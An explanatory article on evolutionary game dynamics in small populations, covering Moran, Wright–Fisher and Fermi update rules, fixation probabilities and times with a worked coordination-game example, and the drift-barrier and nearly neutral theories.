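# Evolutionary dynamics in small populations: Moran processes, fixation probabilities and long-run outcomes

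## What finite population size changes

Evolutionary dynamics is the study of how the make-up of a population changes as its members reproduce, imitate one another and disappear. The members may be competing bacteria, lizards with different mating habits, or people who copy whichever neighbour seems to be doing well. The task is usually to predict which behaviours will spread and which will vanish. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, covers cases where an individual's success depends on what others do. Its standard equations describe very large populations and leave out chance. Population geneticists had long used models of small populations, including one by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which each step copies one individual and removes another. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues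 (2004) applied Moran's process to evolutionary games. They counted eight outcomes for two competing strategies in finite populations, compared with three generic outcomes in the infinite-population theory.

A few terms recur throughout. A type (or strategy) is a heritable way of behaving: parents pass it to offspring, or others pick it up by imitation. Population size, N, is the number of individuals that the model can replace one by one. With two types, A and B, the population state is simply how many of the N are A. Fitness is the weight that decides how likely an individual is to leave a copy, and here it depends on a game. Individuals meet in pairs, and a payoff matrix lists what each earns:

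| | against A | against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A earns | a = 5 | b = 1 |
| B earns | c = 2 | d = 3 |

The running example uses these numbers. Selection strength, w, sets how much payoffs affect fitness. A common choice is fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff, so everyone is equally fit at w = 0 and fitness equals the payoff at w = 1.

Drift is change in the proportions of types due to chance alone. For example, a large bacterial colony might be half type A and half type B, with both types equally fit, when a food shortage kills all but four cells. The survivors are all A with probability 1/16 and all B with probability 1/16, so one type disappears with probability 1/8. The other has then reached fixation, meaning that it makes up the whole population.

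### The prediction without chance

Write x for the share of A. An A individual in a very large, well-mixed population earns on average π_A = ax + b(1−x), and a B individual earns π_B = cx + d(1−x). The replicator equation says that a type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. For two types this becomes

dx/dt = x(1−x)(π_A − π_B) = x(1−x)[(a−b−c+d)x + b − d].

Nothing changes at x = 0 or x = 1, where one type is missing. There can also be a point in between at which the two payoffs are equal:

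x* = (d−b)/(a−b−c+d).

Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out the possible cases:

- dominance: one type earns more whatever the mix, and takes over from any starting point (A does so if a > c and b > d);
- bistability: each type does best against itself (a > c and d > b), so x* is unstable and the starting point decides the winner. These are coordination games;
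- coexistence: each type does best when rare (a < c and b > d), so the population settles at x*;
- neutrality: a = c and b = d, and every mix stays where it is.

The game in our running example is bistable. Its equation is dx/dt = x(1−x)(5x − 2), which changes sign at x* = 2/5. A population that starts above 40% A goes to all A, and one that starts below 40% goes to all B.

Each individual earns 5 in a population of A's and 3 in a population of B's, so everyone is better off if all are A. A is also risk-dominant, meaning it is the best reply to an even mix of the two types, against which A earns 3 and B earns 2.5. In a coordination game, this is equivalent to having the larger basin of attraction, which here is the 60% of starting points above x*. The type that earns more in a uniform population is not always risk-dominant. If B earned 4 rather than 2 against A, a population of A's would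 still earn more than a population of B's, but x* would rise to two thirds and B would be risk-dominant.

### What a finite population adds

In a population of ten with nine B's and one A, the A meets only B's and earns 1. Each B meets the A once for every eight meetings with other B's, and earns an average of (2 + 8×3)/9, or about 2.9. Under the replicator equation, A would die out. In the Moran process with w = 1, though, the A has a 1 in 27 chance of being the next to reproduce, because its fitness is 1 out of a total of 27. If its offspring then replaces a B, there are two A's. With repeated luck, the number of A's can reach five, and from there on A earns more than B.

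How likely is that? Traulsen and Hauert derive an exact formula for any process that replaces one individual at a time. Applied to the Moran process and the running game at w = 1, it gives these chances that A takes over:

| Share of A at the start | Infinite population | N = 100 | N = 10 | Types equally fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | about 2 in a million | 2.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 6.5% | 21% | 30% |
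| 50% | 100% | 90% | 58% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | over 99.9% | 87% | 70% |

A's chance of taking over now rises gradually with its starting share instead of jumping at 40%, and the rise is more gradual in the smaller population. A population of ten that starts with equal numbers of A and B ends up all B about 42% of the time, even though A has the higher payoff at that mix and everyone would be better off if all played A.

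Each of those runs eventually ends with all A or all B. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, show that this happens if individuals can abandon any type that is in use but not yet universal, and nobody switches to a type that has died out. From every mixed state, there is then some chance that an unbroken series of replacements will eliminate a type. Because this chance keeps recurring, a type is eventually lost with probability one, and without mutation it cannot return. This holds even for coexistence games, where the replicator equation predicts that the two types coexist indefinitely. Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time to fixation in such games grows exponentially with N, so in a large population the mixture is permanent for practical purposes.

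A newcomer's type can take over by luck alone, so its chance of doing so is usually compared with a neutral benchmark. Eventually, every member of the population descends from just one of the N individuals present at the start. If all are equally fit, each has the same chance of being that ancestor, so a single newcomer's type takes over with probability 1/N, and the type of i identical newcomers does so with probability i/N. Taylor and colleagues say that selection favours A replacing B if a lone A's fixation probability exceeds 1/N, and opposes it if the probability is lower. In the population of ten, the lone A's type takes over with probability 2.2%, or about once in 45 attempts. This is below the 10% benchmark, so selection opposes the replacement even though it sometimes happens.

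Finite size also changes average payoffs, independently of chance. Nobody plays against themselves, so if there are i A's in the population, each A meets i − 1 other A's while each B meets all i. In the running game this moves the break-even point from 40% to 44% when N = 10. In other games it reverses the prediction. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. In an infinite population A earns more than B at every mix. In a population of 21 or fewer, B earns more at every mix and selection favours B. The simplest case is a population of one A and one B, who meet only each other, so A gets 1.02 and B gets 3. A has the advantage at every mix only once N reaches 102.

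### When it is safe to leave drift out

Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, argues that the phrase "infinite population" makes no sense if taken literally. Evolution is change in the relative frequencies of types, and a fraction such as 40% of an infinite number of organisms is undefined because it requires dividing infinity by infinity. According to Abrams, biologists use the phrase as a figure of speech for leaving out some effect of drift. Sometimes they mean a limit as N grows, sometimes just a large population, and sometimes neither. Abrams also discusses a textbook simulation with N = 5,000 that uses the number only to determine when to stop, and calculates each generation's frequencies from the previous generation's with no randomness. A finite N therefore does not guarantee that a model includes drift, so anyone judging its predictions has to check for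 a random step.

The limit reading does have solid mathematical support. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) splits the movement of x into a steady push from selection and a random part, and shows that the random part shrinks as 1/√N, so a population a hundred times larger has a tenth of the noise. Traulsen and Hauert illustrate this with a game that A dominates, simulated 100,000 times from a start of 20% A. With N = 100 the runs soon spread over a wide range of mixes, while with N = 10,000 they stay in a narrow band. In the infinite limit the whole distribution is concentrated on a single path, a result stated mathematically in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008).

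Which path the population follows depends on the update rule, which determines who copies whom. Traulsen and colleagues found that pairwise imitation leads to the replicator equation above, whereas the Moran process leads to an "adjusted" version that divides by average fitness. The difference affects only speed when there are two types in one population, but it can matter a good deal when two populations play against each other. In their simulations of a cyclic game between males and females under the Moran process, the population moved towards the mixed equilibrium when it was above a critical size and away from it when it was below.

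Benaïm and Weibull bound the probability that a finite population strays far from the path the replicator equation predicts. For two types in one population, the probability that the shares deviate from that path by ε or more during a fixed period is at most 2e^(−cε²N), for some positive constant c, once N is large enough. This bound falls exponentially with N, but halving ε requires four times the population to keep the same bound. N must therefore be much larger when the population starts close to x*, where a small error changes the winner, than when it starts far away. In the table, the infinite-population forecast is still wrong one time in ten with N = 100 and an even mix.

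The guarantee also covers only a fixed period. If N stays fixed and the process runs for longer, it may leave the neighbourhood where the equation places it and never return. Benaïm and Weibull show that the time before it leaves grows exponentially with N. This is often long enough to ignore the departure, depending on how far ahead the forecast has to reach.

Whether the replicator result holds depends on Nw, the product of population size and selection strength, because weaker selection gives drift more influence. Traulsen and Hauert find that when Nw is much larger than 1, the result holds in the sense that a rare type at a disadvantage has no significant chance of fixation. When Nw is much smaller than 1, fixation probabilities stay close to the neutral benchmark, however large N is. Morandotti and Orlando (2025) prove a consistent result in *Replicator Dynamics as the Large Population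 Limit of a Discrete Moran Process*. They let the population grow while selection weakens and the time step shrinks, and recover the replicator equation for any number of types. Their conditions imply that w must fall more slowly than 1/N, so Nw must grow without bound. If w falls at the same rate as 1/N, additional terms remain in the equation.

So the replicator equation is reliable when the population is large, selection is appreciable, the time span is limited and the starting point is well away from x*. Otherwise, one has to work with the finite process.

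### The order of work, and three questions

Each step of a finite-population analysis depends on the choices before it. The analyst first picks an update rule, computes fixation probabilities under it, and sets the strength of selection. The next step is to add mutation, because without it the process stops at the first fixation. With mutation, the analyst can calculate the share of time the population spends with each type and find which state is stochastically stable, meaning that it keeps a positive share as the mutation rate approaches zero. The analyst then checks how long these outcomes take to arise and which individuals can replace which others, before comparing the results with laboratory evidence. For AI systems, the analyst must also decide what counts as the population size N when a few model lineages each run in very many copies.

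How much of this an analyst needs depends on the question.

1. Will this newcomer take over? The fixation probability answers that, with 1/N for comparison. For a lone A among nine B's in the running game the answer is "probably not", at 2.2%.
2. Which type is common in the long run? This needs the traffic in both directions. A lone B among nine A's succeeds even less often, in about 1.7% of attempts, so if mutations are rare and equally frequent both ways, the population spends more of its time at A.
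3. How long will that take? With N = 100 and w = 1, a lone A's chance of taking over from B is about 2 in 10 billion. Some four billion A newcomers would come and go, on average, before one succeeded. The long-run answer is still A, but a population that starts at B will stay there for any period that an analyst is likely to care about.

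## Choosing an update rule and computing the fixation probability

The update rule determines who gets copied, who gets replaced and how many individuals change at once. Three rules recur in the literature: the Moran process, the Wright–Fisher process and the Fermi process. Once the analyst has picked a rule, they can calculate the probability that a newcomer's type takes over, although only approximately for Wright–Fisher.

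### Three rules

One step of the Moran process goes as follows.

1. Pick one individual to copy, with probability proportional to its fitness.
2. Pick one individual to remove, with every member equally likely.
3. Put the copy in the vacant place.

The number of A's can therefore rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. Selection acts only on births, and deaths are a pure lottery. This suits populations of steady size in which births and deaths go on all the time, such as cells in a tissue or bacteria in a vessel that a steady flow keeps at constant density. (Models that pick the death first behave much the same when everyone can replace everyone, but not on networks.)

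The Wright–Fisher process, which also comes from population genetics, replaces everybody at once.

1. Let every individual contribute offspring to a very large pool, in proportion to its fitness.
2. Draw N offspring from the pool at random. They are the next generation, and all the parents disappear.

This suits annual plants, or insects that breed once and die. A type's numbers can change by any amount in one generation, and in principle a single parent could produce all N members of the next.

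The Fermi process is a model of imitation. It belongs to a family called pairwise comparison, because only two individuals matter at each step.

1. Pick two individuals at random, a learner and a role model.
2. Let the learner adopt the role model's type with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(π_learner − π_model))), where π is each one's payoff.

The S-shaped function in step 2 is the Fermi function from statistical physics, and β ≥ 0 is the selection strength. When payoffs are equal, the learner switches half the time. A larger β makes the learner copy higher earners more reliably, and as β goes to infinity, only the order of the payoffs matters, however small the gap. At modest β, learners often copy someone who is doing worse. The rule suits people or firms that look at one other person or firm and decide whether to copy them.

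### The objection that nobody decides

Moran designed his process for genes, which offspring inherit without choosing. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) object to using the Moran process for behaviour because it "contains no decision step", so the individual picked for replacement must take whatever type it is given. The Fermi rule lets the learner refuse, but the learner still judges by what the role model earns, which can be a poor guide to what the learner would earn after switching.

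The Moran and Fermi rules can favour free-riding even when each player would earn more by contributing. Suppose two players may each put one unit into a pot, which is then tripled and shared equally. If only one contributes, the contributor ends up with 0.5 and the free-rider with 1.5. If both contribute, each ends up with 2. The free-rider would therefore gain by contributing (from 1.5 to 2), and the contributor would lose by stopping (from 0.5 to 0). Both rules still push the pair towards free-riding, because the free-rider earns more than the contributor in the mixed state.

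Foster and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed state, and that individuals also occasionally switch type at random, equally often in both directions. Then, under either rule, cooperators make up at most half the population in the long run, even when each player would always do better by cooperating. Cooperators can exceed half under introspection dynamics, in which a player compares its payoff with what it would earn by switching, and under aspiration dynamics, in which a player compares its payoff with a target level.

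The objection is good where agents can work out their own alternatives, and weaker where they can see results but not the reasons for them. Players who introspect can also adopt a type that nobody currently uses, so no type is ever permanently lost and there is no fixation probability to compute. The analysis below therefore applies to processes in which types spread only by copying.

### Deriving the formula

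The Moran and Fermi processes both change the number of A's by at most one per step, and the same short derivation covers them and every other process of that kind. Traulsen and Hauert set it out in full. Let i be the number of A's. Write T⁺ᵢ for the probability that the next step raises it to i + 1, T⁻ᵢ for the probability that the next step lowers it to i − 1, and φᵢ for the chance that A eventually takes over from i. If there are no A's they cannot take over, so φ₀ = 0, and if there are only A's they already have, so φ_N = 1. Anywhere in between, the chance from i must equal the average of the chances after one more step:

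φᵢ = T⁻ᵢ φᵢ₋₁ + (1 − T⁻ᵢ − T⁺ᵢ) φᵢ + T⁺ᵢ φᵢ₊₁.

Rearranging gives

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = γᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁), where γᵢ = T⁻ᵢ / T⁺ᵢ.

So each extra A improves the chance of takeover by some amount, and γᵢ is the factor by which that amount changes from one A to the next. The first A contributes φ₁, which is the fixation probability ρ_A that we want. The second contributes ρ_A γ₁, the third ρ_A γ₁γ₂, and so on. All N contributions together must take the chance from 0 to 1, so

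ρ_A × (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁) = 1,

and therefore

ρ_A = 1/(1 + Σ ∏ γ),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1 and the kth product is γ₁γ₂⋯γₖ. To start from i A's instead of one, add up the first i contributions.

The last contribution is the difference between A's fixation probability starting from N A's and starting from N − 1. This is the probability that a single B takes over a population of A's, ρ_B. Hence ρ_B = ρ_A × γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁, and the full product is the ratio ρ_B/ρ_A.

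The fixation probability depends only on the ratio of T⁻ to T⁺. Steps that leave the population unchanged don't affect which type takes over, but they do affect how long it takes.

For the Moran process,

T⁺ᵢ = [i f_A / (i f_A + (N−i) f_B)] × (N−i)/N,

T⁻ᵢ = [(N−i) f_B / (i f_A + (N−i) f_B)] × i/N,

where f_A and f_B are the fitnesses at that mix. Nearly everything cancels and leaves γᵢ = f_B/f_A. For the Fermi process, γᵢ = e^(−β(π_A − π_B)).

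### Constant fitness

The oldest case is the one without a game. Suppose that A always has fitness r and B always has fitness 1. Then γ = 1/r at every mix, the sum in the denominator is 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1), and adding up this geometric series gives Moran's formula:

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

At r = 1 every term in the series is 1, so the sum is N and ρ equals the neutral benchmark of 1/N. For a type with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), the formula gives 14.8% in a population of ten and 9.1% in a population of a hundred. The neutral benchmarks are 10% and 1%, so the advantage multiplies the chance of fixation by about 1.5 in the smaller population and about 9 in the larger one. As N grows further, ρ approaches 1 − 1/r. A newcomer with this advantage therefore still fails about ten times out of eleven, because its lineage can die out by chance while it has only a few members.

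### The running game with ten players

In a game, fitness depends on the mix of types, so γ has to be calculated at each i. This example uses N = 10, selection strength w = 0.1 and fitness = 1 + w × payoff. The alternative formula, fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff, gives the same γ when its w is 1/11, because the two fitnesses then differ only by a common factor, which cancels. Using w = 0.1 in the alternative formula would give a ρ_A of 8.2% instead of the 8.4% found below, so a quoted w means little without its fitness formula.

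As before, nobody plays against themselves, so with i A's the average payoffs are

π_A = [5(i−1) + (10−i)]/9 = (5 + 4i)/9,

π_B = [2i + 3(9−i)]/9 = (27 − i)/9.

The fitnesses are then (95 + 4i)/90 and (117 − i)/90, and

γᵢ = (117 − i)/(95 + 4i).

| Number of A's (i) | γᵢ | Product γ₁⋯γᵢ | Chance that A takes over from i | Types equally fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.172 | 1.172 | 8.4% | 10% |
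| 2 | 1.117 | 1.308 | 18.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.065 | 1.394 | 29.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.018 | 1.419 | 40.9% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.974 | 1.382 | 52.8% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.933 | 1.289 | 64.4% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.894 | 1.153 | 75.2% | 70% |
| 8 | 0.858 | 0.989 | 84.9% | 80% |
| 9 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 93.2% | 90% |

The nine products add up to 10.92, so ρ_A = 1/11.92 ≈ 0.084. Multiplying ρ_A by the last product gives ρ_B = 0.816/11.92 ≈ 0.068.

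Both fixation probabilities are below the benchmark of 10%. Selection opposes a lone A among B's and a lone B among A's, as expected in a coordination game, but it opposes the B more strongly. At w = 1 the probabilities were 2.2% for A and 1.7% for B, so cutting selection to a tenth of that strength brings both much closer to 10%, with A's still higher.

In the row for four A's, γ is still above 1, so the next change is slightly more likely to remove an A than to add one. A's chance of taking over is nevertheless 40.9%, slightly above the neutral benchmark of 40%, because the disadvantage at four is tiny and selection favours A when there are slightly more A's. A's overall chances therefore become better than neutral slightly before selection starts to favour A.

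### The closed form for the Fermi process

A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, which makes the Fermi process easier to handle. The payoff difference is always a straight line in i, π_A − π_B = ui + v, with u = (a−b−c+d)/(N−1) and v = (bN − dN − a + d)/(N−1). The kth product is then

γ₁γ₂⋯γₖ = e^(−β[uk(k+1)/2 + vk]).

Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, replace the remaining sum by an integral and obtain a formula for any selection strength and any starting number. Written for average payoffs, the chance that k A's take over is

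φₖ ≈ [erf(ξₖ) − erf(ξ₀)] / [erf(ξ_N) − erf(ξ₀)], with ξₖ = √(β/2u) × (uk + v).

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve and which any statistics package can evaluate. For coexistence games, u is negative and a related function replaces erf.

In our running game at N = 10 and β = 0.1, ξₖ is (5k − 22)/30. The closed form gives a lone A a fixation probability of 8.14%, and the exact sum of the products gives 8.13%. For a lone B, the exact probability is 6.0%.

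These are lower than the 8.4% and 6.8% of the Moran process, although the selection strength is nominally 0.1 in both. In the Moran process payoffs also raise everyone's fitness well above 1, so a given payoff gap is a smaller proportion of the total. Adding 10 to every payoff makes this plain. The Moran ρ_A rises from 8.4% to 9.1%, closer to neutral, while the Fermi figure does not move at all, because only payoff differences enter. (The two rules do agree when selection is weak enough.)

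A payment common to all players has no effect under the Fermi process, which is convenient but can hide something important. In a public goods game, everyone receives the same share of the pot, so the share cancels when two players compare payoffs. Foster and colleagues point out that the Fermi process therefore predicts the same level of cooperation whatever the pot is multiplied by.

When the payoff difference is the same at every mix (u = 0), the sum has a closed form and gives ρ_A = (1 − e^(−βv))/(1 − e^(−βvN)). This is Moran's constant-fitness formula with r = e^(βv).

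### Why Wright–Fisher has no such formula

The Moran derivation worked because the fixation probability from i depended only on those from i − 1 and i + 1. In the Wright–Fisher process, the next generation consists of N independent draws, each yielding an A with probability i f_A/(i f_A + (N−i) f_B), so any mixed state can lead to any number of A's from 0 to N. With one A in the running game at N = 10 and w = 0.1, the next generation has a 40% chance of containing no A's and about a 5% chance of containing three or more. In one Moran step from the same state, the A's disappear with probability 9%, increase by one with probability 8%, and otherwise stay the same. Because the Wright–Fisher process can jump between distant states, its balance equation for each φᵢ involves all the others. A computer can solve these equations for a given N and a given game, but they do not reduce to a sum of products.

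The usual way out is a diffusion approximation, which treats the share x of A's as a continuous quantity that makes many small random moves. It needs only two ingredients, the average change in x per unit of time, a(x), and the variance of that change, b²(x). The chance of fixation from x is then S(x)/S(1), where

S(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp(−2 ∫₀ʸ a(z)/b²(z) dz) dy.

Suppose that A has a small constant advantage s, so that its fitness is 1 + s against 1. Over one Wright–Fisher generation a(x) ≈ s x(1−x) and b²(x) ≈ x(1−x)/N. Their ratio is the constant sN, the integrals are easy, and a single newcomer (x = 1/N) has

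ρ ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

With s = 0.1 and N = 100, this is about 18%, twice the 9.1% that Moran's formula gives. N Moran steps, in which one individual may be copied several times and another removed straight away, produce about twice as much random variation as one Wright–Fisher generation. A beneficial mutant is therefore more likely to be lost by chance under the Moran rule. An analyst who takes a fixation probability from a source that uses the other rule can be off by a factor of two for this reason alone.

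The approximation is good only when the population is large and its moves are small, so selection must be weak. For strong selection, *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues, 2016) gives upper and lower bounds on the fixation probability instead. It covers games in which A has the higher fitness at every mix, by a margin that does not vanish as N grows. Both bounds have the form (1 − q^i)/(1 − q^N), which is Moran's formula with q in place of 1/r, and the lower bound has the larger q. They imply that a single favoured newcomer's chance of fixation does not shrink to zero as the population grows. The proof does not cover coordination games like ours, because A is not fitter at every mix.

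### How long fixation takes

A fixation probability is silent about time, and two different averages fill the gap. The unconditional fixation time is how long it takes, after a newcomer appears, until the population is uniform again, whichever type wins. The conditional fixation time counts only the cases in which the newcomer's type takes over. Both follow from a balance equation like the one for φ, with one step added each time the process moves. For a single A in a process that changes one individual at a time, Traulsen and Hauert arrive at

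unconditional: t = ρ_A × Σₖ Σₗ (1/T⁺ₗ) γₗ₊₁⋯γₖ,

conditional: t_A = Σₖ Σₗ (φₗ/T⁺ₗ) γₗ₊₁⋯γₖ,

with k running from 1 to N − 1 and l from 1 to k (when l = k the product is 1).

For the running game at N = 10 and w = 0.1 under the Moran process, the unconditional time is about 24 steps and the conditional time about 82. The gap is large because a lone A's type dies out in 92% of cases, after about 19 steps on average. If the types were equally fit, the times would be 28 and 90 steps, from the neutral formulas N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)) and N(N−1).

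Both of these times are shorter than neutral, for different reasons. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, find that weak selection changes the two averages through different parts of the payoff difference ui + v. The change in the unconditional time depends only on v, which in a large population is close to b − d, the newcomer's advantage or disadvantage when it is rare. In our game a rare A is at a disadvantage, so it disappears sooner. The change in the conditional time depends only on u, and when u is positive, as it is here, successful takeovers are quicker. Weak selection makes A's successful takeovers slower than neutral ones if A is better at every mix but its lead shrinks as it spreads.

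A lone B that takes over from nine A's also needs about 82 steps on average, even though it succeeds less often. *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations* (Antal and Scheuring, 2006) proves that the two conditional times are equal for every game and every population size. Reversing any route from one A up to N gives a route from N − 1 A's down to none. The probabilities of the two routes differ by a factor that is the same for all routes, so it cancels when we consider only successful attempts.

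Antal and Scheuring also work out how the conditional time grows with N under the Moran process:

| Type of game | Steps to fixation, in large populations | The same in generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one type dominates | about N ln N | about ln N |
| coordination | about N ln N | about ln N |
| types equally fit | about N² | about N |
| coexistence | exponential in N | exponential in N |

These growth rates omit constant factors. The row for coordination games is easy to misread because the conditional time measures only the successful attempt, not the wait for one. In these games, a takeover becomes exponentially less likely as N grows, but a successful one is fast because a single mutant must pass the break-even point before it dies out.

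In coexistence games, a fixation probability alone can mislead badly because fixation can take so long. Traulsen and colleagues use the example of a snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a drift and each would rather the other shovelled. Clearing the road adds 1 to each driver's payoff, and the work subtracts 0.5, split between them if both shovel. The replicator equation predicts a stable mix with two thirds cooperators. In a population of 20 with β = 1, the formula gives a lone cooperator a better than 99.9% chance of taking over, but this takes on the order of a billion steps on average, or some 50 million generations. Anyone who looked at the population in the meantime would find a mixture, so the forecast that cooperators take over would be correct but useless.

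The average fixation time can be a poor summary. Traulsen and colleagues simulated the full distribution of fixation times for a single defector at N = 20 under fairly weak selection. In a prisoner's dilemma, the times clustered around the average. With no selection, occasional very long runs pulled the average well above the most common value. In the snowdrift game, the distribution was so flat that the average had hardly any predictive value, so it is better to quote a range for games of that kind.

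### Common errors

Choosing the wrong benchmark is probably the easiest mistake to make. A's 8.4% has to be set against the neutral 10%, not against 50%, the replicator equation's 0% or B's 6.8%. (For large populations under weak selection, the one-third law gives a quick test of whether a newcomer beats 1/N.)

One generation of the Moran process is N steps, so the 82 steps above are about eight generations, whereas one step of the Wright–Fisher process is a whole generation. In the Fermi process, learners often don't switch, so many steps change nothing. Altrock and Traulsen find that with equally fit types its conditional fixation time is 2N(N−1) steps, twice the Moran figure. They also note that in earlier papers either member of the pair could switch, which removes the doubling. Two correct simulations of the Fermi process can therefore give times that differ by a factor of two.

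Fitness must be positive because it is used as a probability weight. If fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, a cooperator who loses 2 and gets nothing back has a payoff of −2 and a fitness of 1 − 3w, which is negative when w exceeds one third. Code that resets negative fitness to zero changes the model, because a type with zero fitness can never be copied. One can instead cap w, as Foster and colleagues do, or define fitness as e^(w × payoff), which is always positive. The exponential definition gives the same γ as the Fermi process, and therefore the same fixation probabilities.

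Papers differ on whether a player's payoff is the total or the average over its N − 1 partners. Traulsen and colleagues use the total, while many others use the average. Under the Fermi rule, using totals multiplies the effective selection strength by N − 1. For the running game at N = 10 and β = 0.1, the lone A's fixation probability is 8.1% with averages and 0.6% with totals.

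## Estimating how often a worse variant takes over by chance

A type that is less fit than the residents can still take over by chance. When fitness is constant, Moran's formula gives the exact probability. The table applies the formula to a single newcomer that is 10% less fit than the residents (r = 0.9) and to one that is 10% fitter (r = 1.1).

| N | Types equally fit | 10% less fit | As a multiple of neutral | 10% fitter | As a multiple of neutral |
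| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 0.80 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 5.9% | 0.59 | 14.8% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.31 | 10.7% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.06% | 0.03 | 9.2% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0003% | 0.0003 | 9.1% | 9.1 |

In a population of five, the worse type takes over nearly as often as a neutral one. It takes over about one time in 17 at N = 10 and about three times in a million at N = 100. The chance falls so quickly because the disadvantage compounds. Whatever the current mix, the next change is 1.11 times as likely to remove one of the worse type as to add one, and the type has to increase all the way to N despite those odds.

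Sample and Allen (2016) point out in *The limits of weak selection and large population size* that, with constant fitness, a newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N only if it is fitter than the residents. This is true at every population size, so shrinking the population weakens selection but never reverses it.

### The threshold between drift and selection

Write s for the fitness difference, so that r = 1 + s. When s is small, Moran's formula is close to

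Nρ ≈ Ns/(1 − e^(−Ns)).

The left side is the fixation probability as a multiple of the neutral benchmark. On the right, N and s appear only as a product, so a 1% disadvantage in a population of 100 has about the same effect as a 10% disadvantage in a population of ten. The multiple is 0.95 at Ns = −0.1, 0.58 at −1, 0.03 at −5 and 0.0005 at −10. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that drift dominates when N times the size of the fitness difference is below about 1. The change is gradual, though, and at Ns = −1 selection already prevents about 40% of the takeovers that a neutral type would achieve.

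Sample and Allen give approximations for the two ends of this curve. If selection is weak enough to keep Ns small, ρ is about 1/N + s/2. If the population is large enough to make Ns large, ρ is about s for a fitter type and practically zero for a less fit one. For a type with a 0.1% advantage in a population of 100, the first approximation gives 1.05%, which is right, and the second gives 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of about ten.

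The exact threshold depends on the update rule. Under the Wright–Fisher process, 2Ns replaces Ns, and geneticists often put the threshold at s = 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size (the size of an ideal population with the same amount of drift).

A better type can still die out when Ns is large. With a 10% advantage at N = 100, Ns is 10, yet a type that starts as a single copy dies out about 91% of the time. Starting with i copies lowers the chance of dying out to about 1/1.1^i, which is 39% at ten copies and 9% at 25. Someone who wants the type to spread could introduce 25 copies at once. If they introduced one copy at a time, they would need 32 attempts for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A single failure is very weak evidence about fitness, because a neutral newcomer would fail 99% of the time.

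### How small losses accumulate

When a worse type takes over, the next newcomer competes against it. Seven successive takeovers, each by a type 10% less fit than the one before, would more than halve fitness. Whether this happens depends on how often worse types arise and how often each one takes over.

In 1973, the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed the nearly neutral theory, which holds that many mutations are slightly harmful and that their chance of taking over depends on population size. If each individual produces a particular kind of mutant at rate μ per generation, a population of N produces Nμ of them. Each takes over with probability ρ, so takeovers happen at rate μ × Nρ. For neutral mutations Nρ = 1, so the rate is μ whatever the population size. Mutations that reduce fitness by 0.1% take over at 95% of the neutral rate when N = 100, but at about one two-thousandth of it when N =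 10,000.

Biologists test this by comparing mutations that change a protein with "silent" ones in the same gene, which are close to neutral. A ratio below 1 indicates that selection has removed some of the protein changes. For genes that code for smell receptors, *Functional Evolution of Mammalian Odorant Receptors* gives a median ratio of 0.608 between humans and chimpanzees and 0.124 between mice and rats. Rodents have generally had larger populations than great apes, so the difference is in the direction Ohta's theory predicts. However, apes may also depend less on smell, which would make the same mutations less harmful to them. The ratio depends on N times s, so a smaller N and a smaller s affect it in the same way.

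The drift-barrier hypothesis, associated with the geneticist Michael Lynch, applies the threshold to improvements, mainly to explain mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours genes that copy DNA more accurately. But each further improvement prevents fewer mutations than the last, and once its benefit falls below about 1/(2Ne), selection can no longer effectively favour it. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues show in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* that in an asexual population the benefit is the number of harmful mutations avoided per genome per generation. If the rate of harmful mutations is 0.01 and a new gene halves it, the benefit is 0.005, which is the threshold at Ne = 100. With Ne = 1,000,000, selection could keep halving the rate until it was about one in a million. Mutations that make copying less accurate are probably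 more common than ones that improve it, so they push the rate back up whenever it drops below the level that selection can maintain.

The hypothesis predicts that species with small populations have high mutation rates, and broadly they do. Lafond and colleagues cite 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per DNA site per generation in humans and 7.6 × 10⁻¹² in the single-celled *Tetrahymena*. *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates* (Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues, 2023) reports the predicted negative correlation across 55 species, even after allowing for relatedness. But species with small populations also tend to have long generations. According to Lafond and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy found that generation time influences both population size and mutation rate, and that population size has no independent effect on mutation rate.

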